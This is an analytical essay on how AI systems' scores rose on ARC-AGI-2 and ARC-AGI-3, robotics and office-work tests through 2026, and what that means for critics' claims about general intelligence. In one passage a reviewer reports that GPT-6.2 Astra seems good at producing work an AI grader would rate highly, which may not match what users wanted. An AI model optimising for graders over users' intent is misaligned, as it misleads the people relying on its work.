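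Every task has its own rule, so a system cannot memorise the answers in advance. The rules require only what the designers call core knowledge, such as counting and recognising objects. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes a second version that keeps these principles but is harder to solve by brute force, meaning trying huge numbers of short programs until one fits the examples. If each step of a program can be any of 100 operations, there are a million three-step programs (100³), which a computer can check quickly, but a trillion six-step ones (100⁶).

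In March 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, released a third version with 135 turn-based games and no instructions. A player has to explore, predict what each action will do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents the games as a test of how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The score for a level depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people:

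score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 100%

A system that needs twice as many actions as a person to complete a level scores 25% on it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the human action count came from the second-best of ten first-time players, and that ARC Prize planned to save money by stopping a system at about five times that count. Any completed level would then earn at least 4%, so a total score below 1% means that a system failed most of the levels, not just that it was slow.

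### How the scores rose

OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. By December, according to ARC Prize (2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 per task. A system that Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54% at $30 per task. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 95.0% for the company's September model.

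Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Its other harness, the provider adapter, uses the developer's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

| Model | Standard harness | With the developer's memory features |
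|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (best score at the March 2026 launch) | 0.37% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The launch score comes from The Decoder, and the 38.3% is OpenAI's own result. The last three rows are less certain than the earlier figures because they come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology site about results that ARC Prize published on 4 December.

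ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares the model with about 500 members of the public. With the provider adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median is an easier standard than the second-best player. Still, ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected even successful AI systems to need many more actions than people.

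By this measure, systems built by companies improved on unfamiliar tasks, going from failing most levels to matching people in less than six months.

However, the measure counts actions, not computation. Astra's 99.9% run cost almost $19,000. Even if it covered all 110 of the 135 games that ARC Prize has not published, it cost at least $170 per game. Human players received about $13 per game before bonuses. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can, and Astra meets that standard in actions but not in cost.

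### Progress outside the main products

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a broader measure that combines many tests into one scale, has also risen. According to Epoch AI, the best score has grown by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Developers have put most of their effort into reasoning models, so the method may not explain the whole difference. Many of the tests also cover skills that companies deliberately train, so a higher score could come from more training in those skills.

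The scores for separate subjects are more useful for testing the diversion claim. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. If the two scales are comparable, Astra is stronger in mathematics, even though customers pay far more for programming than for mathematical proofs.

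OpenAI and Anthropic have also used their models on problems with no obvious customers. On 23 November 2026, each published a proof of a 1979 conjecture that some mathematical expressions are easy to define but impossible to calculate efficiently with ordinary arithmetic. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof passed three independent checking programs, though there was no public record of a full review by mathematicians.

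Robotics provides a more direct comparison. Dettmers doubted that AI would master physical work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives these scores for two successive versions of a model that Anthropic sells mainly for programming and office work:

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Reduction in the gap to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (FrontierSWE v2) | 56.3% | 69.9% | 31% |
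| Controlling a simulated two-armed robot (RoboDojo) | 27.6% | 64.9% | 52% |

Fable 5.2 improved more at controlling robots, which is not Anthropic's main business, than at the task Anthropic mainly sells. Anthropic says the improvement extends to tasks the model was not explicitly trained for, and that the model beat most systems built specifically for robots. However, outsiders cannot check the training data, and companies choose which improvements to advertise. A simulated robot also tolerates more error than a real one.

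Computers can check a proof, run a program, and detect whether a simulated robot has put a block in the right place or a player has completed a level of an ARC game. These successes therefore do not rule out a narrower version of the critics' worry, that companies' methods work well where a computer can judge the result and less well elsewhere.

### Training for the type of test

A test of unfamiliar tasks stops working once developers know what kind of task to expect. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all reported ARC scores when releasing models, so a good score had become a selling point. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that even carefully designed puzzle sets can become vulnerable as developers collect training data aimed at them.

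Claude Opus 5 was an early case that raised this suspicion. It scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record on the standard harness, and Anthropic had developed it after the format of the games became public. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better logical reasoning. But on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 and roughly tied with two other models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

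In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning says this pattern fits training on similar games, although his test cannot identify the data Anthropic used. If the model was trained on such games, it learned the genre and not just a set of answers, which is a kind of generalisation, but a much weaker one than being able to learn any game a person can.

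Small systems also show that a high score on ARC-AGI-2 does not require broad ability. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on one version of the test. That is far higher than the 2025 score of o3, which could also write software and answer medical questions. Progress on ARC is therefore the strongest evidence of general intelligence when the same model also improves at many other tasks, as the leading commercial models have.

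### Memory and learning on the job

The difference between the two harnesses could mean that the models depend on outside help. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from 7.8% to 38.3% to keeping the model's reasoning between moves and condensing old history instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness.

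Chollet accepted such settings as fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objects to harnesses that contain knowledge about the test, but not to general features available to every customer, as long as the developer reports the settings and the cost. In an experiment with Duke University, a harness built by hand for one game took Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on that game, but the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar one because the people who built the harness had done the learning. Letting a model keep its own reasoning gives it no hints about the game, and human players also remember what they were just thinking.

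But the standard harness does show a weakness. At its low reasoning setting, Astra scored 98.0% when the adapter preserved its reasoning and only 17.5% when it had to rely on its own notes. It could evidently discover the rules, but often failed to write down what it would need later.

Someone in a new job has the same problem over a much longer period. An employee who learns in January that a client hates phone calls should still know it in June. Without continual learning, a language model can keep such lessons only in notes or stored conversations. Software can partly make up for this. The winning entry in ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, gives a model a complete record of what it saw and did, and lets it search the record with code. A year of office work would produce a much longer record than a few games do, so it is unclear how far this method can replace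 continual learning.

The games also don't account for the experience a model gets before the test. A system can learn quickly from new experience because it has already seen an enormous amount of related material. In November 2025 Sutskever said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, which he regarded as a fundamental problem. Astra's results are evidence against his claim if it refers to learning a new game in a few dozen moves, but not if the comparison includes training data, of which people need far less.

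### Uneven results at ordinary work

The leading models are still unreliable at much of the work that companies sell, although the diversion claim implies that they should do best there. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that top Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of its employees. Hindustan Times reports that the best score on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, is only 53.9%, achieved by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

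Part of the problem is consistency. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports a test in which models answer questions about real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of them correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally difficult, a model that was right 91% of the time would get about that result (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62). Even with accuracy that high, a business would save much less time than it might expect if it had to check every answer to find the wrong 9%.

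Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra handles extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He adds that it seems very good at producing work an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This is one reviewer's judgement, though he says most of the feedback on the model was negative. His account fits the idea that training rewards whatever developers can score automatically.

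The commercial workflows and the ARC games both have many steps, but the games have fixed rules and a definite end. An office task may have an unclear goal, missing information and instructions that change. The models' uneven results match this difference more closely than they match whether companies sell the work.

### How the critics have responded

Chollet has become more positive about commercial systems since 2024, when he said OpenAI had delayed AGI by several years. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize, which he co-founded, described reasoning systems as a new technology as important as the invention of large language models, but said AGI would still need further ideas. He and his colleagues argued in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that these systems still reason well only where their training has covered the relevant knowledge.

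ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" and its results meaningful progress towards generalisation, but also wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not raise the standard after Astra passed. Its reason is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. In these statements, ARC Prize did not withdraw Chollet's claim about the delay, which concerned secrecy and neglected alternatives as well as the limits of language models.

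Other critics have changed their views less. In September 2026, LeCun still said that language models were not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He and Chollet can disagree about the same scores because LeCun expects an intelligent system to learn how the physical world behaves, which puzzle games test only in a very simplified form. The robot results are more relevant to his view and may become harder for him to dismiss if models repeat them on real robots.

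Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". "Jagged" means superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. Such a system may be close to general intelligence if that is defined by breadth, but judging it by learning efficiency would first require knowing whether it can learn to do the tasks it is bad at.

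Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, to test whether a system can create new ideas instead of applying known ones. Earlier versions used tasks that ordinary people find easy, so a low score clearly showed that the system lacked something. A low score on the new version could be harder to interpret, because most people also find it hard to invent something new on demand.

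### The missing comparison

Rapid progress weakens the claim that the companies' favoured approach leads nowhere, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that commercial pressure delayed general intelligence. If leading models reach some level of ability in 2026, their scores would not show whether a more varied field would have reached it earlier, say in 2022, or later, say in 2035.

The scores also do not show that commerce caused the progress. Companies paid for the computing power and staff behind these models, but a government that spent as much on the same methods might have made similar progress. It might also have published more of its findings, which would have helped researchers with other approaches.

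The ARC Prize competitions allow a small comparison with work outside the large companies. Yi-Chia Chen, who won on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, worked with a nonprofit Austrian research initiative. According to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), her system scored 91.25% with open-source AI and no internet access. The previous year's winner had scored 24.03%. A small team can therefore come close to the frontier developers on one kind of puzzle within about a year of those developers' breakthroughs, and this team's methods are public.

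But open-source AI may include models that companies paid to train, so Chen's result does not show what researchers could have done without commercial investment. The model with 76 million adjustable numbers is a better example, because its makers trained it from scratch. It is about 5,000 times smaller than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B but scored higher than the 2025 winner, though on a different set of puzzles. Its score may mean small, unusual approaches deserved more attention than they got, or only that solving grid puzzles requires much less than general intelligence.
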